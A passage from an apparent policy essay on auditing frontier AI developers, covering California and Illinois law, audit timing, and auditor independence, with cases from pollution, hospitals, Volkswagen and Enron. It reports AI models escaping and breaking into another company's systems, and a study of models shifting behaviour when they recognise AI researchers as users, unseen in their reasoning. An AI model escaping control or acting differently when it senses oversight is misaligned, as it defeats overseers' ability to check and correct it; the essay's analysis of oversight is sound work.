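The same argument would be harder to make today. The *Preparedness Framework* still exists as a separate document, which OpenAI (2026) says includes practices beyond current legal requirements. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which now has legal force in California, defines its middle level of cyber capability in nearly the same words as the old High rating. But where the older document lists required safeguards, the new one only describes what a model at that level can do, with some examples, and OpenAI promises "appropriate safety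 mitigations" in a later section. A watchdog could not point to a specific misalignment requirement there that OpenAI had broken.

Anthropic, another frontier developer, had already divided its policies in a similar way. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Anthropic published a separate compliance document shortly before California's law took effect, instead of using its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. The compliance document sets out levels of risk but does not commit the company to particular safeguards at each level. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its voluntary promise to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not believe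 that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. (Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, which campaigns for stronger rules.)

Keeping two documents is reasonable. If every ambitious promise became enforceable, a cautious company would make fewer of them, and researchers would have less room to try new safeguards. The law also partly covers the voluntary document, because developers may not make materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. But a reader who finds the detailed policy first may assume that the state can enforce all of it.

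After the July escape, some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards at the center of the February dispute, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (Fortune, 2026). In August the company paused its largest planned run of one kind of training while it strengthened its controls and prepared another version of the *Preparedness Framework*, according to *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company also asked California to require monitoring of models during development, although it had lobbied against the original law. A company can go beyond its legal duties when it sees a reason to, but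 OpenAI took these steps after its models had broken into another company's systems.

### Why governments let companies write the plan

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out the theory behind such laws in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A government that wants less soot from factories can require a particular filter, or it can limit how much soot each factory emits and let the factory choose its method. Under management-based regulation, the government instead requires each factory to study its own hazards, write a plan to control them and carry it out. Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach suits industries in which companies differ too much for one required technology to work and regulators cannot easily measure the results.

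Frontier AI meets both conditions. The models change quickly, and a regulator cannot measure the risk of a catastrophe the way it measures soot. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who says the law's lack of detailed rules is arguably a strength because officials cannot yet define the best standards.

Requiring companies to write plans has worked in other industries. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared factories in US states that required pollution-prevention plans with factories in states that did not. The factories that had to plan cut their toxic releases by roughly 30% more, although the effect faded after about six years. The data came from the factories' own reports, but this was true of both groups.

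Critics object that companies may produce paperwork instead of safety. In 2009 BP filed a plan for dealing with oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico, and the US regulator approved it. The plan listed walruses among the local wildlife, and one of the experts it named had died in 2005. The following year, the Deepwater Horizon disaster spilled oil into the Gulf for 87 days.

Requiring a company to write a safety plan is much more likely to improve safety, rather than just produce paperwork, if someone outside the company can recognize a bad plan. American meat plants write their own food safety plans, but government inspectors visit the plants and test for salmonella, so a poor plan is likely to show up in the results. In contrast, nobody can count the catastrophes that an AI company's safety framework has prevented. Regulators have a reason to rely on companies' plans when results are hard to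 measure, but the same difficulty makes it hard to know whether the plans work.

Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that when no public standard exists, a company's own documents tend to define what the law means in practice, and courts may refer back to them. It proposes testing whether a rule lets a regulator judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. California's list of required subjects and its ban on misleading statements pass this test, but the thresholds and safeguards, which matter most for safety, do not.

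### Keeping score from outside

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

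A company that scored zero on security may have protected its model weights well but withheld the details to avoid helping thieves. The scores therefore measure disclosure more directly than conduct, and they favor companies that publish a lot. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

In 2026 the Midas Project instead compared companies' frameworks with particular releases. Gallagher describes a rule that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, adopted in August 2025. It barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. xAI may have been right about the rule's purpose, but because it had committed to a number, outsiders could see the conflict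 and ask about it.

A case involving Google was harder to check. Google's framework promises new evaluations when an update brings meaningful new capabilities. In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3. The updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only Google could confirm it.

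## Audits scheduled in advance

An outsider with access to Google's internal records could have established which model Deep Think was running on. From 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to show such records to an outside auditor once a year. These are scheduled audits, so unlike in an unannounced inspection, the developer will normally know when the auditor is coming and what the auditor intends to examine.

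### The yearly audit in Illinois

The duty comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (AISMA). It applies to large frontier developers, using the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law. The duty begins on January 1, 2028. If a company first crosses the thresholds after that date, the duty applies to it 90 days later.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with one section of the act. That section requires the developer to write and follow a safety framework, publish transparency reports, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and avoid misleading statements. The duties to report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them directly. But the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds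 to incidents, so the auditor does have to check whether the developer follows that part of it.

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. To protect secrets, it may require the auditor to read files on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions against theft are reasonable, but an auditor who cannot keep copies will find it harder to notice that a document has changed since last year.

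The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, which should let a reader tell whether the auditor tested any models or only read about them.

The report goes to the developer first. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Officials may ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact what they see. The act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected the state to obtain one in some cases. However, the audit provisions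 do not require the developer to supply it.

A bad report can lead to a penalty only if the Attorney General sues. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the same limits apply to a developer that skips the audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more, so a thorough audit could cost a developer about as much as the maximum penalty for skipping one the first time.

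The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit and does not mention unannounced visits. A developer and its auditor could agree to such visits in their contract, but neither has to.

### What notice gives the audited company

Advance notice gives a company time to prepare. The law firm Cooley advises developers to start well before the first audit, because governance that can withstand an audit may take a long time to build. It also suggests reviewing how they document safety tests and incidents, and considering which communications legal privilege might protect. Much of this preparation benefits the public. If a company appoints a competent head of security because of an upcoming audit, it will probably still have one six months later. But notice also allows a company to tighten its filters for the week of the audit and loosen them afterwards.

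A company that knows what the auditor plans to examine can also influence what the auditor samples. Frontier developers have many models, including early versions, research models, previews for business partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and readers assume the result applies to the whole company. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a developer's public chatbot reliably refuses to help with hacking, while the company's own engineers use a version of the same model without those safeguards.

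In theory, AISMA reduces this problem because the framework must cover the developer's frontier models in general, including the risks of internal use. But an auditor can ask for a model's test results only if they know the model exists. The company keeps the list of models and may also suggest which ones the auditor should examine in the limited time available. Even an honest company can distort the result this way, because its flagship product is usually the best documented and the easiest to show.

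A company that has notice of an audit also knows when nobody will be checking. Even a company that does not exploit this will change its systems between audits. Brundage and colleagues call the resulting problem "configuration drift". A developer can change a model's risks without changing the model itself, by connecting it to new tools, relaxing a filter, rewriting its standing instructions or sending some users' questions to a different model.

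Suppose an auditor approves a coding assistant in March. The developer lets it send emails in April, loosens a filter in June because it annoys customers, and replaces the underlying model in September. In December the March report is still on the company's website, but it describes a product that is no longer available. AISMA requires a new transparency report when the developer deploys a substantially modified model, but the developer writes that report itself, and the auditor need not return until the next yearly audit.

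### Known dates and random dates

An audit can miss a breach if the company knows the date in advance. Suppose a developer has promised to monitor how its staff use a powerful internal model, but switches the monitoring off when its computers are busy, on 25% of days. If the auditor checks only what is happening on the day of a scheduled visit, the company can make sure the monitoring is on that day, which reduces the chance of catching the breach to zero.

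Now suppose the auditor makes four one-day checks on random dates. Each check has a 75% chance of falling on a day when the monitoring is on, so the chance that at least one check finds it off is:

1 − 0.75^4 ≈ 68%

With twelve checks, the chance rises to:

1 − 0.75^12 ≈ 97%

The calculation assumes that the company cannot predict the dates or switch the monitoring back on between the auditor's arrival and the check. It also assumes that the dates are independent, that the company does not change its behaviour after a check, and that a check always detects a breach if there is one.

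The least realistic assumption for AI is that a check always detects a breach, since even experts may disagree about whether a safeguard is working. If a check detects only half of the breaches present at the time, four checks have about a 41% chance of finding a breach and twelve have about an 80% chance. Random checks also often miss rare breaches. A company that breaks a rule on only three days a year, perhaps in the rush before a product launch, has about a 97% chance of escaping four perfect checks and a 91% chance of escaping twelve.

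An auditor on a scheduled visit can learn much more from records than from observing a single day. A complete log of the monitoring system would show every day it was off, regardless of when the auditor arrived. Advance notice would then help the company hide a breach only if it could alter the log or omit part of it, or if the breach left no record.

Game theorists have studied the problem as the "inspection game" since the 1960s, originally for arms control. Each day an inspector decides whether to visit, and a company decides whether to comply. A company that knows the inspector's schedule complies on the days of visits and breaks the rule on the others, so the inspector finds nothing. Visits are expensive, so the inspector cannot come every day and does best to choose the days at random.

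The condition for compliance given earlier, *g* < *p* × *F*, shows how many visits the inspector needs. Suppose a breach earns the company $10,000 a day, and it pays a $1 million penalty each time an inspector finds it in breach. The company then loses money by breaching if the chance of a visit on any given day is above 1%, which takes about four visits a year. If the breach earns $100,000 a day, the inspector needs about 37 visits. The inspector only has to keep the dates secret. Publishing the number of visits in advance may even help, because a company that knows the odds has a reason to comply.

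### Air pollution, hospitals and diesel cars

The best evidence on the effect of known inspection dates comes from air pollution monitoring in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many monitoring stations measure fine particles only once every six days, and publishes each year's calendar in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to measure the air on the other five days as well, at 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013.

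Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored ones, a small gap that is about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. But the gap exceeded 7% when pollution in the previous month had been above the legal standard for the yearly average, and it disappeared when the air had recently been clean. An average over all sites therefore understates the gap in the counties most likely to fail the standard.

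Weather or traffic could not easily explain a pattern that repeats every six days. Zou also checked places where nobody had a reason to cheat, and found no gap around stations that measured every day or around stations that followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When a six-day station closed, the gap around it disappeared, mainly because the air became dirtier on the days the station used to monitor.

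The satellite data do not show who was cutting pollution. Local governments probably played a part, since they face penalties when a county fails the standard. They were about 10% more likely to issue public air quality warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy, on monitored days. Zou estimates that the monitoring schedule influenced about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data. These warnings may have done some good on the day, but they also made the official record look cleaner than the air people usually breathed.

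More frequent checks seemed to help. Around stations that measured every third day, the gap was less than 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou found signs of gaming at some of these stations too.

Some local governments may also have influenced which days entered the record. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether monitors tended to shut down when officials had forecast bad air. They examined more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with this suspicious pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Most places showed no such pattern, but a missing measurement is especially convenient for a county near the limit because it looks like a technical fault.

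Hospital inspections provide evidence about a different effect, that of an inspector's presence. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects each one every 18 to 36 months without announcing the date, according to AcademyHealth. The inspectors stay for a week, and the staff know they are there. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients who arrived during inspection weeks with those who arrived in the three weeks before or after. The study covered older and disabled patients on the public Medicare programme at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012, as *Lower Mortality During TJC Surveys* describes.

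Healthcare Dive reports that 7.03% of patients who arrived during an inspection week died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of other patients. That is about one death fewer for every 550 patients. In major teaching hospitals the rate fell further, from 6.41% to 5.93%. Barnett and colleagues found no significant difference in how many patients the hospitals admitted or how long patients stayed, so the hospitals do not seem to have improved the figures by turning patients away. In Harvard Chan School's *Patients’ chance of dying decreases during hospital inspections*, Barnett attributes the drop to staff giving better care when they know they are being observed, much as drivers slow down when they see a police car.

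The hospital study did not compare announced visits with unannounced ones, so it cannot show how much difference notice makes. It does show that surprise has limits, since an inspector who arrives unannounced and stays for a week may see only one ordinary morning before staff start behaving better than usual. To learn about an ordinary week, the inspector has to look at records from before the visit.

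Volkswagen cheated on an emissions test whose procedure it knew in advance. American regulators tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected signs of the test, such as a steering wheel that stayed still while the wheels turned, and turned the pollution controls up. On the road, the software turned them down. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove two Volkswagens on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment and found that one emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. They published the results in 2014. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted the deception, which involved about 11 million cars.

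The researchers caught Volkswagen by changing the test. Surprise visits to the laboratory would not have caught it, because the cars would have passed on any day of the year. For AI audits, this means a company should not know the test questions in advance, just as it should not know every audit date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors run their tests where the developer cannot watch or influence them, and that developers promise not to train models on the auditors' questions.

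### Models that respond to who is asking

An AI model may adjust its behaviour to its audience without anyone having intended it, whereas a Volkswagen engineer had to write software to recognise the test. In August 2026, the research lab Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, in which Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues reported that models behave slightly differently when they appear to be talking to well-known AI researchers.

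The researchers gave two of Anthropic's Claude models information about who was using them. The study used 280 identities, split equally among prominent people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The models then predicted what they would do in an ethical dilemma, estimated their chance of solving a hard problem, graded another answer, and responded to requests that might be harmful. The user's identity was not directly relevant to any of these four tasks.

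The average effects were small. When the user appeared to be a prominent AI figure, the models were 1.4 percentage points less confident that they would act as they had predicted and 1.5 points less confident that they could solve a hard problem. They also gave grades that were 0.11 points lower out of ten. They refused borderline requests about as often as for ordinary users. Some individuals produced larger effects. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its own predictions fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious.

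Models from other companies showed the effect too. In a narrower test of 24 models from several companies, 22 expressed less confidence in their predictions to Askell than to ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. Some models often mentioned the user's identity in their visible reasoning, as Gemini 3.5 Flash did in 63% of cases, but the latest GPT and Claude models almost never did. In the main experiment, Claude mentioned it in fewer than 1% of trials, so an auditor who read only the reasoning would almost certainly miss the effect.

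Zhong and colleagues do not think these shifts are obviously harmful, and their experiments covered a narrow set of situations, none of which was an actual audit. When they repeated the experiment on a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, safety researchers again produced most of the largest shifts, but not the same ones. The results do not show that models deliberately deceive auditors. A shift of one or two points would rarely change the outcome of an audit unless the model was very close to a threshold.

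The study raises a practical problem for auditors, whose names and employers a model might recognise. They could test under invented names, but Zhong and colleagues point out that many safety tests already do this and may miss behaviour that appears only with real and important people. An auditor could instead run the same tests under several identities and compare the results to find differences that testing under one identity would miss.

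### Why auditors give notice

Despite these problems, auditors in most fields announce their main visits, for good reasons. One is that much of what they examine changes slowly. A developer cannot spend a month inventing a working safety committee that has a year of minutes, members who remember its arguments, and past decisions that the rest of the company followed. If it tries, interviews with a dozen employees are likely to expose it.

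Scheduling an audit in advance helps ensure that the right people and documents are available. An unannounced visit may achieve very little if the head of security is abroad, and the developer may need days to set up a secure room and computer for reading sensitive files. A company that guards valuable model weights should also be suspicious of strangers who ask to see them, so an inspection regime that trained guards to admit unannounced visitors would create a security risk.

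Making checks unpredictable or more frequent also costs money. The EPA chose a fixed calendar partly because random dates would have been harder to administer. According to the EPA's 1993 figures, measuring once every six days cost about $21,000 a year per station, and measuring every day cost about $41,000. Daily measurement provides six times as much data for about twice the money, and leaves no days unmonitored. When measurement is mostly automated, constant checks can be better value than occasional ones. This is less true of work that needs experts on site, and AI has few qualified auditors.

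Advance notice can also make companies more candid. Employees who have had time to find the relevant documents may give fuller answers than those who feel ambushed, and an auditor who finds a problem in a cooperative company can help fix it.

An auditor can also add unannounced checks to a scheduled audit. Financial auditors, for example, announce their yearly audit but sometimes count a company's cash or inventory without warning.

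### Matching the timing to what is being checked

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine each part of a company as often as it changes. They would assess governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for settings that can change at any moment. An audit's conclusion would lapse when the conditions it depended on no longer held. They reserve unannounced inspections for the most demanding kind of audit, which they consider infeasible today.

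They also count a company's security among the things that change slowly. A security system's design does change slowly, but whether the guard checks badges on a Sunday night can change from week to week, and an auditor can learn that only by turning up on a Sunday night. The table adds to their scheme both this distinction and how easily a company could change something just for a visit.

| What the auditor checks | How easily a company could change it for a visit | Suitable timing |
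|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities, staffing and safety culture | With difficulty | A scheduled audit once or twice a year |
| Logs and records of decisions | Easily, unless the records resist tampering | A scheduled visit at which the auditor picks the sample on the spot |
| Training runs, releases and incidents | The company often controls the date | A review that the event itself triggers |
| Filters, tools and behaviour of a released model | Within minutes | Continuous monitoring, or random tests from ordinary accounts |
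| Everyday security at offices and data centers | Within hours | An unannounced inspection |

AISMA's yearly audit suits the first two rows best. For releases and internal use, the act relies on the developer's own reports. It does not require continuous monitoring of released models or unannounced inspections. Outsiders can test a released model on random dates, but for internal models an auditor would need the right to choose the dates and systems. The act's provision for "reasonably necessary" materials might support such a demand, but the details will depend on the auditor's contract with the developer, which selects and pays the auditor.

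## Auditors chosen and paid by the company they audit

A developer that selects and pays its auditor can take its business to another auditor. AI audits are too new to show how much this matters, but accountants, credit rating agencies and pollution auditors have worked for the companies they judge for decades, and researchers have measured some of the effects.

### What independence means

Auditor independence means having no financial, personal or organisational ties that reward the auditor for a favourable finding. An auditor who owns shares in the developer is not independent, nor is one whose sister runs the developer's safety team. An auditor who reports honestly despite such a tie is still not independent.

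Accountants distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. Independence in fact is a state of mind in which the auditor judges on the evidence alone. Independence in appearance means that a reasonable and informed outsider would believe the auditor can do this. An auditor that gets half its income from one client may still write a damning report about that client, and would be independent in fact but not in appearance. An auditor with no visible ties to the company may appear independent while hoping for a job there.

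The rules regulate auditors' ties to the companies they audit because nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind. Saying that an auditor has a structural conflict of interest, one that comes from how the regime is arranged, is therefore not an accusation of lying.

### How honest auditors produce mild reports

The choice of auditor can bias the result even if every auditor reports exactly what it believes. Whether a safeguard is adequate is often a matter of judgement, and competent auditors disagree. Suppose 40% of them would approve a developer's system for monitoring its models. An auditor picked at random approves it 40% of the time. If the developer first talks to five firms about how they would approach the work, the chance that at least one of them would approve is:

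1 − 0.6^5 ≈ 92%

The developer hires that firm. The calculation assumes that the firms judge independently and that the developer can guess their views from a sales meeting, which it often can.

Payment affects the audit less directly. Most audit rules ban fees that depend on the result, but under a flat fee, a company that regards the audit as a formality will take the lowest bid. The lowest bidder can afford the fewest hours, so it finds fewer problems.

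The prospect of repeat business can be worth more to an auditor than the fee for the current audit. An auditor might earn $1 million a year from a developer and hope to keep the work for nine more years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client from 5% to 25%, it costs the auditor an expected $1.8 million (0.2 × $9 million). An auditor that also does consulting work for the developer has even more income to lose, and it can end up judging a safeguard that it helped to design.

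A company that is allowed to keep audit reports private can commission audits from three firms and publish only the most favorable report. The public then doesn't learn that the other two firms were stricter, so those firms get no credit for it.

Auditors may favour the company that hires them without noticing. In 2002, Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged the accounts in several ambiguous cases. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules. No company had paid them, so the role alone was enough to shift their judgement.

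### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence from real audits comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment there that changed how some factories got their auditors and kept the existing arrangement for the rest.

A court created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections were not controlling pollution. Each factory with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, for about a day each, measured the factory's air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

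The safeguards were strong on paper. The regulator certified every audit team and had to recertify it every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. If a factory broke the limits, the regulator could close it or cut off its water and electricity.

Auditors and factory owners told Duflo and colleagues that, in practice, a factory could buy a report for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (a few hundred dollars at the time). A thorough audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, but factories paid about 24,000 on average. The regulator's review of auditors was mostly a formality. Many of the auditors the regulator respected most had reduced or stopped their audit work to focus on consulting.

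The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. In the control group, factories went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the other 233, the researchers made several changes at once:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per factory in the first year.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings. These were the back-checks.
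- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also back-checked a sample of control factories so the researchers could measure the accuracy of audits in both groups. In the control group, an audit report was 29 percentage points more likely to show compliance than a back-check of the same pollutant at the same factory. Auditors typically reported false readings just under the legal limit. The new system cut the 29-point gap by 23 points, or about four-fifths.

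Some audit firms worked in both groups, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. They too reported more truthfully on the factories assigned to them than on the factories that had hired them. The same firm behaved differently depending on who had chosen it, who was paying and whether anyone might check, so the false reports did not come only from a few crooked firms.

In a survey several months after the last audits, pollution at the treated factories was lower by about 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Nearly all of the improvement came from factories with very high water pollution, where the regulator was most likely to impose a costly penalty. The regulator saw only summaries of the back-checks, so the back-checks could not have deterred the owners directly. Owners were responding to the audits, which now gave the regulator accurate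 readings.

The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because the new auditors were randomly assigned, better paid and subject to back-checks all at once. Accuracy did improve further, though, once their pay depended on it. The regulator evidently found the results convincing, since it adopted random assignment and double-checking in January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that funds evaluations and supported this one.

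Parts of the Gujarat case may not carry over to AI. A second technician can probe the same chimney and get a comparable number, but two teams assessing a developer's safety culture may disagree in good faith, so it is hard to pay either for accuracy. Gujarat also had dozens of certified auditors for hundreds of similar factories, while AI has a handful of frontier developers, each with its own systems, and few people qualified to examine them.

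The regulator's powers also matter. In the year before the study, it had cut off utilities to about 10% of the factories at least once. Owners had reason to care about a truthful report because it could lead to a penalty. An AI developer that faces a maximum fine of $1 million has less to fear from such a report. 3ie also credits local politics, since even the industry and its auditors broadly agreed that the old system had failed.

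The bias itself seems more likely to carry over, because it came from an ordinary commercial relationship and persisted in Gujarat despite certification, compulsory rotation and the threat of losing a licence.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Gujarat's auditors were small firms selling cheap reports. But Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved the accounts of Enron, an American energy company that hid debts and inflated its profits.

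In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen also did much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly auditing its own work. In February 2001 a group of Andersen's partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew its accounting was aggressive. They also noted that the fees might reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep Enron. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's experts on accounting standards, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from the account.

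Enron admitted in November 2001 that it had overstated its profits over several years by a total of nearly $600 million, and it filed for bankruptcy the next month. Staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had shredded Enron documents as the scandal broke, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had instructed the jury wrongly. By then Andersen had lost its clients and almost all of its staff.

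Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which took the choice of auditor away from a company's managers and gave it to a committee of independent directors. The act also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It requires the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to another partner after five years, and a member of the audit team to wait a year before taking a top finance job at the client.

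The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee auditors, who had largely policed themselves until then. The board registers audit firms, reads the files behind a sample of their audits, and can fine or ban them. A levy on listed companies and brokers funds the board, so no single company can punish it by withholding money.

Companies, through their directors, still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues point out that Congress did not require companies to change audit firms regularly, although three former heads of the US financial regulator had testified in favor of such a rule.

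The board's inspections show that even a respected profession can produce a lot of poor work. In 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because the board deliberately picks many risky ones, and a weak audit does not mean the accounts were wrong. But readers of those companies' accounts could not tell the weak audits from the sound ones, and without the board they would not have known there was a problem.

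A body that inspects audit firms also has to guard against those firms. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG, another of the large firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, partly through former board employees whom KPMG had hired. They used the lists to revise the files for those audits before the inspections. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

### Does reputation keep paid auditors honest?

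Defenders of the system reply that an auditor's business depends on its credibility, so a firm with hundreds of clients would be foolish to risk them all to please one. On paper, Andersen fits this argument. Enron's $52 million was less than 0.6% of its worldwide revenue, which was about $9.3 billion in 2001.

But individual partners write a firm's audit reports. Enron was the most important client of Andersen's Houston office, and losing the account would have hurt the partner in charge of it far more than it would have hurt the firm. The market punished Andersen severely, but only after investors and employees had lost billions of dollars.

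An auditor also has more than one reputation. Investors and the public may value strictness, while the companies that hire auditors may value leniency. Duflo and colleagues build this into a model of the Gujarat market. In simplified form, an auditor who gets no extra payment for a false report still gains from filing one when:

*B* > *q* × *V*

Here *B* is the extra future business that a reputation for leniency attracts, *q* is the chance that the regulator discovers the false report and bars the auditor, and *V* is the future business that the auditor would then lose. If *B* is $200,000 and *V* is $4 million, the auditor gains from lying unless *q* is at least 5%. When *q* is close to zero, as it was in Gujarat before the experiment, a company doesn't need to bribe the auditor.

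Credit ratings provide similar evidence. Companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate them, and the agencies' reputations were supposed to keep the ratings honest. About 80% of the complex mortgage-related securities that Standard & Poor's rated AAA, its top grade, between 2005 and 2007 had fallen below investment grade by mid-2009. Some of that was bad forecasting. But one study cited by Duflo and colleagues compared an agency paid by issuers with an agency paid by investors, and found a wider gap between their ratings where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

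Reputation helps keep auditors careful when mistakes come to light quickly and the public can trace them to the auditor. If an auditor approves a chatbot's hacking safeguards and users defeat them within a week, the mistake will be public. But an auditor who wrongly approves safeguards against a rare catastrophe may never be found out, because the catastrophe may not happen. The few organisations that now evaluate frontier models also depend on the respect of a small research community, which probably keeps them more careful than the Gujarat auditors were. They may become less careful once audits are compulsory and larger firms compete for them on price.

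### Paid audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit checks whether they meet their legal duties, which include removing illegal content, explaining how recommendations work, and assessing and reducing risks to society, such as harm to children.

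To count as independent under the act, an auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. The same firm may not audit a platform for more than ten years running, and its fee must not depend on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to data and premises and answer its questions.

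The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it is either of the last two, the platform has a month to say how it will carry out the recommendations or why it won't. The platform must publish the report within three months of receiving it. It may cut confidential passages from the public version, but the European Commission gets the full text, whereas a developer in Illinois sends the state a redacted copy.

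Many of the first reports, published in late 2024, gave negative overall opinions. This is evidence against the view that a paid auditor will always approve its client, but it is weaker than it looks because a platform that fails a single duty gets a negative overall opinion. Auditors found it easiest to be strict about precise duties, such as whether a platform's terms of service contain the required information. On the broad duty to reduce risks to society, they often had to rely on benchmarks supplied by the platform, which can make an audit lenient even if the auditor doesn't intend it.

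The Commission opened an investigation of X in December 2023 and announced provisional findings against the company in July 2024, months before X's first audit report appeared.

The act also shows that legislators can make companies pay for oversight without letting them choose who does it. The Commission charges the same large platforms a yearly fee to cover the cost of supervising them. But the legislators left the platforms to both choose and pay their auditors.

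### What the American AI rules require

The White House accord of September 2026 calls for an outside auditor but is vaguer about it than the European act is. The auditor should assess whether a company's internal controls work, including those meant to stop models from hacking into other systems. The board committee receives the auditor's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems, as Mascellino describes. Like the audit committees of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, this committee gives the auditor someone to report to besides the managers whose work the auditor is judging.

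The accord does not say who counts as independent, who is qualified to do the assessments, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap. One developer could hire a demanding auditor and another could hire the firm that designed its controls, and both would have kept their promise. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments and would probably gain business from the minimum qualifications and accreditation he recommends. The criticism is still correct, and anyone can check it against the accord, which is two pages long.

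*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in early December 2026 to each hire an external auditor by December 31. They have until January 31, 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place, so they will choose their auditors before they finish writing the standards the auditors will apply. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges remain voluntary.

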